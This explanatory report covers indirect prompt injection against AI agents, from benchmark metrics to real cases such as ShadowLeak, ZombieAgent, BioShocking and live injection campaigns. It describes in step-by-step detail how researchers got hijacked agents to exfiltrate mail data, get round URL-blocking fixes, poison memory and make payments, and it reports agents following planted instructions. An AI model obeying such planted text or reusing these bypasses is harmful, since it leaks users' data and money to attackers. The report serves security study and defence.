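# Protecting reasoning agents from hostile text that arrives in the middle of a task

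## How outside text enters an agent's reasoning, and how attacks are measured

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It writes its reasoning, calls a tool such as a web browser or a mail client, reads what the tool returns, and reasons again. Much of what it reads comes from strangers. A web page, an email or a product review can contain a sentence meant only for the agent, telling it to do something its user never asked for, and agents sometimes obey. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. They have demonstrated it on deployed products since 2023 and have proposed protections that range from extra training to designs that keep outside text away from the agent's plan.

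### One loop, one stream of text

The loop in its present form goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At each step the agent picks its next action based on its context, which is everything it has seen and done so far. *ReAct* added a second kind of action, the thought, which is free text that changes nothing in the outside world and gets no reply, but joins the context, where later steps can use it. A thought might split the task into parts, pull the useful line out of a long page, or revise a failed plan. In 2022 a model needed a few worked examples in its prompt to do this, whereas today's reasoning models learn in training to write a long chain of thought before they answer or act.

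*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent runs, represents each step as a thought, a choice of tool, the arguments passed to that tool, and the observation that comes back. A trajectory is the user's instruction followed by a series of these steps. The observation is the weak point because the agent did not write it and the next action depends on it.

A tool result reaches the model as text appended to the text it already has. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's entire input as a single continuous stream of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The stream contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the agent's past reasoning and the tool results, with tags marking which role each stretch belongs to. OpenAI documents a similar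 structure for its programming interface, a single list of input items, each with a role, in which system and developer instructions take precedence over the user's. Sample code in *Request for example of a custom tool Function Call back*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, appends the tool's output to the list that already holds the request and resends the whole list. With a reasoning model, the developer must also send back the reasoning that came with the tool call.

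Only a label inside the text separates an instruction from data, and the model has to have learned to respect that label. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. An attacker who types database commands into a web form exploits a similar confusion, but parameterised queries prevent this completely because the database engine can never interpret the input as an instruction. A language model has no equivalent protection, since all it does is predict the next token from all the tokens so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be preventable in the way SQL injection is. This argument is about whether prevention can be guaranteed, so testing is still needed to find out how often a given attack works on a given model.

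### A hijacked mailbox

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three unread emails. The second is from a stranger and ends with instructions to find the latest password-reset email and forward it to an outside address. The labels in this invented trajectory come from Pinjari and Saint-Germain.

| Step | What the agent thinks and does | What the tool returns | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs to know what is unread; lists the inbox | Three senders and subject lines | Benign |
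| 2 | Opens the first message | A colleague's note about a meeting | Benign |
| 3 | Opens the second message | A supplier's query, with the planted instruction at the end | Injection point |
| 4 | Concludes that the forwarding comes first; searches for the reset email | The reset email | Hijacked |
| 5 | Forwards it to the outside address | A confirmation | Hijacked |
| 6 | Goes back to the summary; opens the third message | A newsletter | Benign |
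| 7 | Writes the summary for the user | Nothing | Benign |

The agent had finished steps 1 and 2 and decided to open the second message before the planted text (the payload) arrived. Everything from the thought in step 4 onwards depends on the payload. Even the harmless-looking steps 6 and 7 depend on it, because the agent writes its summary with the payload, the two hijacked calls and its own thoughts about them still in context. The thought in step 4 probably deserves the most attention, because there the agent restates the stranger's instruction as its own plan. The context then contains the instruction twice, and the second copy is labelled as the agent's own reasoning.

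The agent may also never return to the user's task, continue it for several steps before acting on the payload, or read the payload and refuse. How the agent behaves affects how easily a hijack can be detected from the record. When Pinjari and Saint-Germain ran a simple classifier on surface features of their trajectories, it caught 88.0% of the hijacks in which the agent never returned to the user's task, but only 23.1% of the delayed ones and 8.2% of those where, as in the mailbox example, the agent strayed for a step or two and then resumed.

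### What the attacker can and cannot do

In a direct prompt injection, the hostile instruction is in the prompt the agent starts from, typically because a user typed it there to get around the developer's rules. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which someone other than the user plants the instruction in material the application is likely to retrieve later. The researchers demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and applications they built themselves. The routes they list include a web page pushed up the search rankings, an email sent to a mail assistant, and a short first payload that directs the model to fetch a longer one.

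One of the indirect routes that Greshake and colleagues list is hard to classify. An attacker hides an instruction in text on a website, and a user copies the text and pastes it into a chatbot. The attack is indirect in that an outsider wrote the instruction, but it arrives in the user's prompt, as a direct attack would. Place of arrival is the more useful test for interpreting experiments, since that is what an experimenter can vary.

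The usual threat model gives the attacker limited powers. In Pinjari and Saint-Germain's version, the attacker controls the content of some tool result but cannot alter the user's instruction, the model's weights or the tools' code. The attack succeeds if the agent takes at least one action that serves the attacker. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) restricts the attacker to a single field, so in a patient's review of a dentist, the attacker may write the body of the review but not the reviewer's name or the star rating.

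### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

InjecAgent, one of two 2024 benchmarks that set the pattern for later tests, pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, giving 1,054 cases. Zhan and colleagues ran 30 agents on them. Each case begins after the agent has called the right tool and received a result containing the attacker's instruction, so the benchmark tests only how the agent reacts. GPT-4, prompted in the ReAct style, carried out the instruction in 24% of cases, and in 47% when a stock phrase demanding obedience preceded it. A version of GPT-4 fine-tuned for calling tools did so in about 7% of cases with or without the phrase. With Claude 2, the phrase reduced the attack's success rate from 11.4% to 3.4%, and Zhan and colleagues suggest that it may have alerted the model.

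*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates a workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank, and pairs 97 user tasks with attacker goals to make 629 security cases. The agent has to work out which tools to call, and some tasks take up to 18 calls. Ordinary code then checks the result, such as whether money was transferred or an email was sent, because a good injection might also hijack a language model acting as judge. The paper also tests how much the attacker needs to know. Against GPT-4o, a payload that addressed the user and the model by their correct names succeeded 47.7% of the time, hardly better than the 45.8% for one that named neither. Getting either name wrong cut the rate to about 23%.

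The 2024 scores on AgentDojo are out of date, but researchers still use the test bed. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairings of user task and attacker goal in AgentDojo, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses it to compare 13 models from six providers.

### What the percentages count

Nearly every test reports an attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. That rate is a product of two things:

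P(success) = P(payload read) × P(followed, given read)

The equation is exact because an agent cannot follow text it never encountered. The last term is the conditional attack success rate. If an agent opens the poisoned file in 40% of runs and obeys in half of those, the attack success rate is 20% and the conditional rate is 50%, so two valid tests could give either figure for the same weakness. InjecAgent measures a conditional rate by design. AgentDojo calculates its rate over whole runs. Debenedetti and colleagues put payloads where an agent solving the task correctly would look, but an agent that goes wrong before reaching the payload still counts as secure.

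Whether an agent counts as having "followed" an injection also depends on its competence. In the first AgentDojo results, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues point out that weak models often fail at the attacker's goal even after the injection has taken hold. One goal in the travel suite never succeeded against GPT-4o. It required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal details, and the agent often did only one of the two. Pinjari and Saint-Germain cite a test of web agents in which simple injections diverted the agent in up to 86% of cases but reached the attacker's full goal in at most 16%. Protection that results from an agent's incompetence will not last once a more capable model replaces the current one.

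Utility is the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Measuring it helps identify agents that score well on security by refusing to do their work, such as an agent that avoids hostile mail by never opening any mail.

Utility = user tasks completed ÷ user tasks set

Debenedetti and colleagues measure utility with and without an attack. Under attack, a run counts as a success only if the agent solves the user's task without any of the attacker's side effects. The mailbox agent would fail on that measure even though its user got a good summary. Most models in their 2024 tests lost between 10 and 25 percentage points of utility under attack.

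Then there is repetition. If a single try succeeds with probability p, and tries are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds (k = 100) is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A 1% success rate is therefore poor protection for an inbox that anyone can write to.

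Real attempts are not independent, though, so the formula can be far off. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes five attacks on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 25 attempts at each. The average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over all 25. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. But some attacks succeeded far more often than the average and others far less, and repetition adds little to an attack that already works or to one that the model reliably refuses. Suppose half of all scenarios have a 2% success rate per attempt and the other half are immune. The average is 1%, but a hundred attempts at each scenario would succeed at least once in only 43% of them.

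Newer models show the same pattern. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan found that strong attacks got through to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. Independence would predict about 38% and 99%. (That the 63% matches the worked example above is a coincidence.)

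Dependence between attempts can also favour the attacker. The formula gives the hundredth attempt the same chance of success as the first, but a real attacker revises after each failure, and attacks built against a particular defence do much better than stock ones. Defenders can learn from failures too, and David C recommends logging failed tool calls as possible signs of an attacker still refining the method.

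A score of zero needs the same careful reading. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, by mid-2026, attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent had succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. That is a very strong result, but if the scenarios amount to 129 independent trials, a true attack success rate of 2.3% would still produce zero successes about one time in twenty. In Gray Swan's more general test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8.

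### Place, timing and resemblance

The question of whether text that an agent reads partway through a task influences it more than its starting prompt combines three comparisons. The mailbox example helps separate them.

If the stranger's forwarding instruction is moved, word for word, into the user's request and the agent obeys it more often, the difference is due to where the instruction appears. This result would be expected, since developers intend the user's words to carry authority and tool results to carry none. The fair comparison uses the conditional rate, which is how often the agent obeys the instruction when it has read it, because an agent always reads its own prompt but may never open the second email.

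Attacks can also differ in timing, with the same instruction appearing in the first email the agent opens or the last of thirty. It is hard to predict which would work better. A long record of work on the user's task might keep the agent on that task, or the original request might be so far back by then that it has less influence. Timing is easy to confuse with position inside a single tool result. Debenedetti and colleagues found that payloads near the end of a tool's response worked best, with average success of up to 70% against GPT-4o, but that finding doesn't show whether an attack works better at step 2 or step 20.

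Alternatively, an attacker can keep the instruction in the same email at the same step but reword it to read like the agent's own notes. Ye and colleagues found that the models they examined identified the source of a text largely by its style, even when the tag around it indicated a different source. A model might therefore trust text that sounds like reasoning as it trusts its own reasoning, wherever and whenever that text appears.

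If researchers compare a blunt command in the prompt with fake reasoning on a web page that the agent reads at step 12, the two attacks differ in where the text appears, when it arrives and how closely it resembles the agent's own reasoning. The researchers therefore cannot attribute a difference in results to any one of these factors.

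## Deployed agents hijacked while carrying out a task

In June 2025 the security company Radware found an attack on a real product that closely resembles the invented mailbox hijack, and named it ShadowLeak. One email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send private details from a user's Gmail account to a stranger's server.

### ShadowLeak

Deep Research, which OpenAI launched in February 2025, spends five to thirty minutes reading sources on a question and then writes a report. If a user connects it to Gmail, those sources can include their own mail. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a user who asks the agent to research the day's emails and check every source that might have information about the process for a new employee.

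One of the emails is a genuine message from the personnel department containing an employee's name and address. Another comes from the attacker and looks like routine office business about a restructuring. Its formatting can hide text from a human reader, for instance by using white letters on a white background. The planted instructions tell the agent to find the employee's details elsewhere in the inbox and then open a URL containing those details. The URL is made to look like a company lookup service, but the server belongs to the attacker, who receives whatever the URL contains.

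The agent sees this text only after it has started the task, when Gmail returns the mailbox contents. It reads both emails, collects the name and address from the first, and opens the link in the second.

Radware needed several attempts to get that far. A plain instruction to send the data to an outside address failed because the agent recognised it as malicious. Presenting the transfer as the user's request failed too. The agent also searched online for unfamiliar links instead of opening them, so the researchers named the browsing tool they wanted it to use and, to make it retry, blamed any failure on a poor connection. After that, the agent sometimes opened the link but left out the personal details. The attack finally worked when they had the agent encode the details first, supposedly to protect them. The model did the encoding itself, so later checks received only a harmless-looking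 string. The researchers could read parts of the agent's reasoning, which helped them see what was stopping each attempt. They concluded that it was relatively easy to convince the model that the task was legitimate but hard to get it to carry out a suspicious action.

Radware reports that the final version succeeded every time in repeated tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces part of the same email and the same user request, but gives a success rate of 50%. Neither company gives the number of runs. Radware had also sent OpenAI a more reliable variant the day after its first report, so the two figures may belong to different versions of the attack. Both figures also depend on the user's broad request. Asking an agent to check every possible source comes close to asking it to open a link that promises more about the new employee, and a narrower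 request might well have produced a lower rate.

The leak never passed through the user's computer, so the user saw nothing and an employer's network monitoring would have missed it. In earlier attacks of this kind, the chat window loaded an image from the attacker's server, and the request for the image carried the data out. Deep Research instead opened the link itself, from OpenAI's servers, without asking for confirmation.

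ShadowLeak was a demonstration in which the researchers sent the email to themselves, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. A Radware spokesperson said the company had not seen anyone exploit the flaw, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. This offers limited reassurance, because customers could not have reported an attack that left no trace on their side.

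### The fix, and the way around it

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a platform for such reports. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September. OpenAI told The Record that it was continually improving its safeguards and welcomed such research, but didn't describe the fix.

According to Radware's next report, *ZombieAgent*, ChatGPT would now open a web address only exactly as it had found it, without adding anything. On 26 September Radware reported a bypass. The attacker's email supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit, and the agent spelled out the stolen text by opening those addresses in order. OpenAI fixed this on 16 December. Radware also used a shared file to plant instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, so that the leak continued in later conversations.

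In March 2026 OpenAI described Safe Url, a check on searches and page visits in Deep Research. It is designed to detect when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, and then either ask the user to confirm or block the step. According to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, addresses already known to OpenAI's web crawler pass, while newly constructed ones do not. An attacker with enough indexed pages could therefore still use them to spell out a message slowly. The post calls the check a significant improvement, but notes that it addresses how data leaves and is not claimed to prevent injection. An email could therefore still persuade the agent to try to send data out.

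### Demonstrations in the summer of 2026

A year later, much of the attention had moved to AI browsers, which click and type inside sites where the user is already signed in. At the end of June 2026, the security firm LayerX published an attack called BioShocking. SecurityWeek's *‘BioShocking’ Attack Tricks AI Browsers Into Stealing Credentials* describes how the researchers asked six agents, including ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Claude's Chrome extension, to solve a puzzle on a web page. The agents had to give wrong answers to advance. Once they had learned that rule, the game led them to hand over login credentials. OpenAI had already marked the problem as fixed in Atlas after LayerX disclosed it in October 2025, according to eSecurity Planet's *BioShocking AI*.

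In July, four research teams broke AI agents within about ten days. In the best documented case, the firm Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could forge a mouse click and start one of nine fixed tasks in Claude for Chrome, including reading the user's Gmail. The attack uses Anthropic's own prompt rather than planted text, needs no request from the user, and exploits a fault in Claude for Chrome's code that is present whichever Claude model is running. This makes it hard to accept the argument in *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) that all four attacks exposed the same flaw. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the default mode still asked the user to approve the task, but a mode called "Act without asking" ran it silently. Manifold reported the problem on 21 May, and The Hacker News found the code unchanged in the version current in mid-July.

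An attack called MemGhost fits the ShadowLeak pattern much better. A single email led an agent to save a false memory, which could later mislead the user. Even a model trained to ignore outside instructions stored the false information in 49% of cases, according to Antipov's (2026) Russian-language report, *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам* ("One email, and the AI assistant is already lying to you").

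On 5 August, the firm Zenity presented attacks on five AI browsers at the Black Hat security conference. Callahan (2026), in *PleaseFix*, reports that hidden instructions in any content the agent read could redirect it, and that some vendors declined to patch. Zahn (2026), in *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, notes that the researchers also defeated the mode in which Claude asks for approval before acting.

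Researchers carried out all of these hijackings as demonstrations, and no victim is publicly known. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* reports that Zenity's research did not confirm widespread exploitation.

### Traps on live websites and in real mail

Criminals have also tried to hijack agents. In the summer of 2026 the security company Zscaler reported two campaigns on live websites in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. Only one of them tried to get money from agents. Its site posed as documentation for a Python software library and was filled with search terms so that an agent looking for help with a coding error might find it. Text placed outside the visible page, and in metadata meant for search engines, presented buying a $3 licence as the routine way to fix the error. The agent could pay by card or send about 0.0012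 ether, a cryptocurrency, to the attacker's wallet. Human visitors saw a similar demand. Zscaler traced ten linked code repositories to the same operator, each pointing to a similar site.

Zscaler then built its own agent, gave it a browser and a payment tool with no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. Four models paid: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two of Meta's Llama models. These payments happened only in the sandbox, so Zscaler overstates the result when it calls it "measurable real-world impact". The figure also counts models that paid at all, which doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds on a given model. The attack was real, but no agent is known to have fallen for it outside the sandbox. The attacker's wallet had received real payments, but they were larger than the sums the site asked for, so they probably came from something else.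 SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that a Zscaler research director suspects the attacker chose small amounts to stay within agents' spending limits.

The other campaign, also a live attack with no known victim, imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text told models to treat the fake site as the official one and rank it first, which could send human users there. When Zscaler also showed the models the real site, none of the 26 accepted the fake. When it didn't, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another.

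By October, attackers were using the technique in ordinary email fraud. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing messages with hidden instructions for AI assistants. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes a campaign observed by another firm, Sublime Security, on 22 October. Financial controllers received fake invoices for around $88,000, with an instruction for email agents encoded in invisible characters. These attacks reached real inboxes, but it is unclear whether any agent acted on the instructions.

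### How common planted text is on the web

In a survey of the public web published in April 2026, Google researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month, for familiar injection phrases. They had Gemini sort the matches, then checked the results by hand. Much of what they found was pranks, attempts to get a business recommended, or notices meant to keep AI agents away. A few injections were crude attempts to steal data. The researchers saw no significant use of the data-theft attacks that security researchers had published in 2025.

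Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the number of cases.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of the same archive. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts, and site operators had written about four in five of the injections. Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387. Of these, 13 were attempts to extract data and more than 4,000 were attempts to protect personal information or copyright. The most common template was a request for random numbers.

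These counts are a poor measure of how often agents are hijacked. About half of the injections in the combined collection were in HTTP headers, technical lines that a server sends ahead of the page, and an agent that receives only the page's text would never read them. On the other hand, many agents can read a single page that ranks at the top of search results. Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models comply with injections they do read, in 5,200 trials where 13 models summarised pages. The highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models given plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The trials used injections that people had posted, most of them crude, so a careful attacker could succeed more often.

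The search method probably misses careful attackers. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of their injections were attempts to override the model's task outright, but they had searched using a list of phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The ShadowLeak email contained no such command, and the payment site Zscaler reported presented its demand as a fix for a software error. Neither survey covers private mail, and Google notes that the archive also lacks most social media.

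### Access the agent already had

In ShadowLeak, the user made an honest request, the hostile text arrived in a tool result, and the agent misused access that the user had already given it, so the attacker needed no password. Reading mail and opening web pages were ordinary parts of the job, and the harm came from combining them. OpenAI says such attacks need a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For Zscaler's payment site, the source was a page of documentation and the sink was access to a wallet. For the AI browsers, the sink was access to the accounts the user had left signed in.

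Two cases only partly fit this category. Manifold's forged click exploited existing access and involved no hostile text. The fake DeBank site was meant to make the agent give bad advice, which would cause harm only if a person acted on it.

None of these cases shows whether the text was more persuasive because it arrived partway through the task. Radware's failed attempts show that wording mattered a great deal, since the blunt and the disguised instructions reached the same agent by the same route. But Radware did not report trying the successful text in the user's own prompt, a comparison needed to measure the effect of its position.

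## The same instruction in the prompt, in a tool description and in a file

In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the comparison that Radware did not report. They planted the same text in many places, including the user's own prompt, and counted how often an agent that read it obeyed. When the text was an instruction to list every file in a project, GPT-5.4 obeyed it 100% of the time in the prompt, 86% of the time in a README (the introductory notes in a software project) and 19% of the time in a source-code file.

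### Thirty long tasks and one payload

Comparing the places where an attacker can hide an instruction requires long tasks, because an agent that reads a single email offers only one. Guo and colleagues built 30 long tasks, mostly by joining shorter ones. Ten coding tasks each put two to five exercises from Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, into separate folders of one project. Ten tool-use tasks each combine six to eight requests from AgentDojo. The other ten take the agent through GitHub, Slack, Confluence and Jira, where software teams keep their code reviews, chat, wiki pages and task lists. Together the tasks contain 36 places where the attacker can hide an instruction, from a restaurant review to the memo line of a bank transfer, and the attacker has 24 goals.

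The payload is a stock template in which only the goal changes. It is written to look like a message from the user and asks for one extra job before the real task. In each run, it appears at the start, middle or end of a single surface. For the coding tasks, the researchers chose files that the agent had opened in all three trial runs without an attack. They counted only runs in which the payload reached the agent, so their percentages are conditional attack success rates. Scripts checked the outcomes, as in AgentDojo.

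### From the user's prompt to a data file

In the coding tasks, Guo and colleagues also put the payload in two places that their imagined attacker cannot normally reach. One was the end of the user's prompt. The other was the end of the description of the agent's command-line tool. A tool description explains to the model what a tool does and how to call it, and the model receives it before the task starts. These are the results for GPT-5.4, as percentages of the runs in which it read the payload:

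| Where the payload was | List all files | Add insecure database code | Copy the system account file | Write biased selection code | Sabotage a command | Delete the account file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 66 |
| Tool description | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| README | 86 | 79 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TODO file | 61 | 59 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Code file | 19 | 11 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
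| Data file | 30 | 28 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

A seventh goal, fetching a risky web page and following the instructions on it, had a success rate near zero from every location, so it doesn't help compare the locations. The simple average success rate over the other six goals was 89% for the prompt, 94% for the tool description, 30% for the README, 21% for the TODO file, 12% for data files and 7% for code files. In this test, text that the agent encountered partway through its task had much less influence than text it had from the start.

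That is the right behavior, since a user who asks for a copy of a file should get one. The payload's claim to come from the user is also more believable at the end of the user's own request than in the middle of a data file, even though the wording is identical. The prompt row is more useful as a control. It shows that GPT-5.4 could copy the account file and did not generally refuse to, so the low rates from files must be at least partly due to where the instruction appeared.

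*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes indirect injection as a mismatch of authority, in which outside content steers an agent without the right to do so. By that standard, the important measure is how close a file comes to the user's level of control. An instruction in a README came within 14 percentage points of the same instruction in the user's prompt when the task was listing files, but fell 83 points short when the task was copying the account file.

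Whether an instruction succeeds seems to depend on the combination of its content and where it appears. A README might plausibly ask for a list of the project's files or a new database function, but few projects need a copy of the system's account records. The request for biased code succeeded slightly more often in code files than in documentation, though the rates are so low that this may be chance. If each combination of ten tasks and three positions ran once, a README figure would rest on about 30 attempts, and 17% would be five successes.

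The user's prompt may also have made agents more likely to obey the instruction in the README. Every coding task began with a request to get familiar with the project and skim the relevant files, including any documentation, which gives an agent some reason to treat a README as guidance. Over all seven goals, GPT-5.4 obeyed instructions in documentation files 2.6 times as often as those in code and data files, and the ratio might well have been smaller without that request.

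### Tool descriptions from strangers

The instruction worked at least as well in the tool description as in the prompt for five of the six goals in the table, and only slightly less well for the sixth. This is harmless if the developer wrote every tool. But many agents use a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), to connect to other people's tools, and whoever runs such a tool also writes its description.

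*Nothing Breaks* (2026), a study of downgrade attacks, placed the payload in a tool's description and a harmless document behind the tool. The attack succeeded 40 times out of 40 on each of two models. A filter that inspected only retrieved documents would have missed it. The paper notes that a tool's description always reaches the model, because the model needs it to choose the tool. General instructions from an MCP server reach the model only if the software around it passes them on. OpenAI's Agents SDK does not, and the attack by that route failed all 40 times. When the experimenters changed the software to pass the instructions on, the attack succeeded all 40 times on both models.

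Guo and colleagues report their comparison of prompt, description and file for only one model. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* covers 13 models, with the same text placed in either a tool's output or its description. GPT-5.4 never followed the text in the output, but followed it in the description in 18% to 41% of runs, depending on the task type. Gemini 3 Flash followed it in 9% of runs when it was in the output and 75% when it was in the description. GPT-4.1 followed it more often in the output (55%) than in the description (7%). Across all 13 models, the output was slightly more dangerous, at 37.5% against 31.5% for the description.

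Only some models give tool descriptions high authority. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both fairly old, obeyed instructions in tool output more often than those in descriptions. Developers have since trained models to rank instructions by their source (the "instruction hierarchy"), which may have made models less likely to obey tool output but not descriptions. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

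In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) found that attacks succeeded more often from tool descriptions than from tool outputs in nine of ten open-weight models, the same pattern as in GPT-5.4. For the five models promoted by their makers for agent work, the success rates were 53% from tool descriptions and 7% from tool outputs. For the other five, the rates were 46% and 17%. The paper treats the payloads as the same in both places, but the figures come from separate sets of 50 and 24 test cases, so differences in the attacks may account for part of the gap.

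A stricter comparison in the same study kept the instruction's wording and the available tools the same, but moved the instruction from the tool output to the user's message. This raised success by 19 percentage points for the models promoted for agent work and by 27 points for the others, which implies success rates of roughly 26% and 43% from the user's message. The direction matches the GPT-5.4 result, although these models also refused many of the instructions when they appeared to come from the user.

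### Source or time of arrival

The prompt and the tool description are in the agent's context when it starts, and the files come later. The drop from the first two to the files could therefore come from the source of the text or from the time it arrived.

Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *ASPI*, ran a test that helps to separate the two. Using 728 pairings of user task and attacker goal based on AgentDojo, they added the attacker's goal to the user's original prompt, sent it in a later message from the user, or planted it in a tool result. These are the success rates for some of their ten models, with an unweighted average for all ten:

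| Model | User's original prompt | Later user message | Tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 66.3 | 52.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.7 | 64.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.7 | 79.4 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68.3 | 66.3 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.5 | 72.2 | 65.4 |
| Average of all ten | 59.9 | 60.3 | 14.4 |

On average, attacks succeeded no less often when the text arrived late, as long as it came from the user. They succeeded much less often when it arrived in a tool result, except with DeepSeek V3.2, which treated the two sources almost alike. The source of the text therefore seems to matter much more than when it arrives. One weakness of the test is that a follow-up message from the user, though late, doesn't interrupt the agent in the middle of its work as a tool result does. Another is that the rates cover all runs, including any in which the agent never read the payload, though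 this is unlikely to explain rates of 0% to 2%, given where AgentDojo places the payloads.

Sehwag and colleagues mainly studied what happens when an agent has to ask the user a question. The agent asks through a tool, and the answer comes back as a tool result. When the answer contained the attacker's goal as well as the missing information, the attack's success rate rose from 1.8% to 34.0% for OpenAI's o3, from 11.1% to 63.1% for Kimi K2.5 and from zero to 12.0% for GPT-5.4, while it stayed at about 2% for Claude Opus 4.7. The text still came through a tool, but one that the agent expected to carry the user's words. The wording also changed, because a language model worked the goal into a natural-sounding reply, so the agent's expectation may explain only part of the increase.

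Guo and colleagues use the name "trust region effect" for their finding that agents appear to trust some regions of their environment more than others. They say the name describes a pattern of behaviour and that they did not measure trust inside the model. An agent might follow instructions in a README more often because instructions are normal there and therefore look relevant to the task, which would produce the same percentages even if the agent did not trust the README more.

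### Differences between surfaces and within them

The other two testbeds also show differences between surfaces. In the workflow tasks, GPT-5.4 spread a phishing notice in 23% of runs when the payload was in a GitHub review comment, 17% when it was in a Slack message, 9% when it was in a Confluence page and none when it was in a Jira ticket. In the tool-use tasks, GPT-4o obeyed instructions in web pages and reviews most often, 55% to 64% of the time depending on the kind of attack, and instructions in emails 19% to 36% of the time.

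Web agents show something similar. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), nearly all the successful injections against Llama 4 Maverick on a networking site came from the "About" section of a profile. Telling the agent to look in that section raised the injection success rate from 52% to 59% across three open-source models, although pointing it to a specific place generally lowered the rate. The increase is small, but it fits the suspicion that agents give some authority to a document when the user sends them to it.

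Position inside a surface mattered most for GPT-4o. In the tool-use tasks, Guo and colleagues found that payloads succeeded 39.5% of the time at the start, 40.1% in the middle and 51.2% at the end. This agrees with the earlier AgentDojo result, but the two are hardly independent, since both used GPT-4o and much of the same material. For GPT-5.4, the start and the end were nearly equal on coding tasks, at 12.6% and 13.0%, while on workflow tasks the success rate was 2.3% at the start and 5.7% at the end. The end is probably the best position for an attacker, but the gain may be negligible against a recent model.

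### Reading order and task length

An agent might obey Slack more than Jira only because it reads Slack earlier. To check this, Guo and colleagues wrote 24 versions of the request for one workflow task with four surfaces, one for each order in which GPT-5.4 could read the surfaces. With five attacker goals and three positions, they had 1,440 runs. Attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time when the agent read the poisoned surface first, 3.5% when it read it second, 5.4% third and 4.9% last. The confidence intervals overlap, and there is no trend.

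At such low rates, only a large effect would have been visible. The differences between surfaces were not very large either, with rates from 1.4% for Jira to 6.9% for Slack. Four readings in one office task are also a poor substitute for comparing a payload at step 2 with one at step 40.

The result is consistent with recency, the researchers' explanation for the advantage of text at the end of a surface. Text at the end is closer to the agent's next action, but the order in which the agent reads the surfaces doesn't change that distance. Whether the agent opens Slack first or last, the Slack message is the newest text in its context when it decides what to do next.

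Task length made a clearer difference. In an extended set of 32 coding tasks, attacks succeeded in 23.8% of cases when the task was a single exercise, 12.2% when it combined two or three, and 10.7% when it combined four or five. This could be because a payload makes up more of what the agent reads in a short task, but combining exercises also changes which files matter to the work. The length of the file that held the payload had no significant effect.

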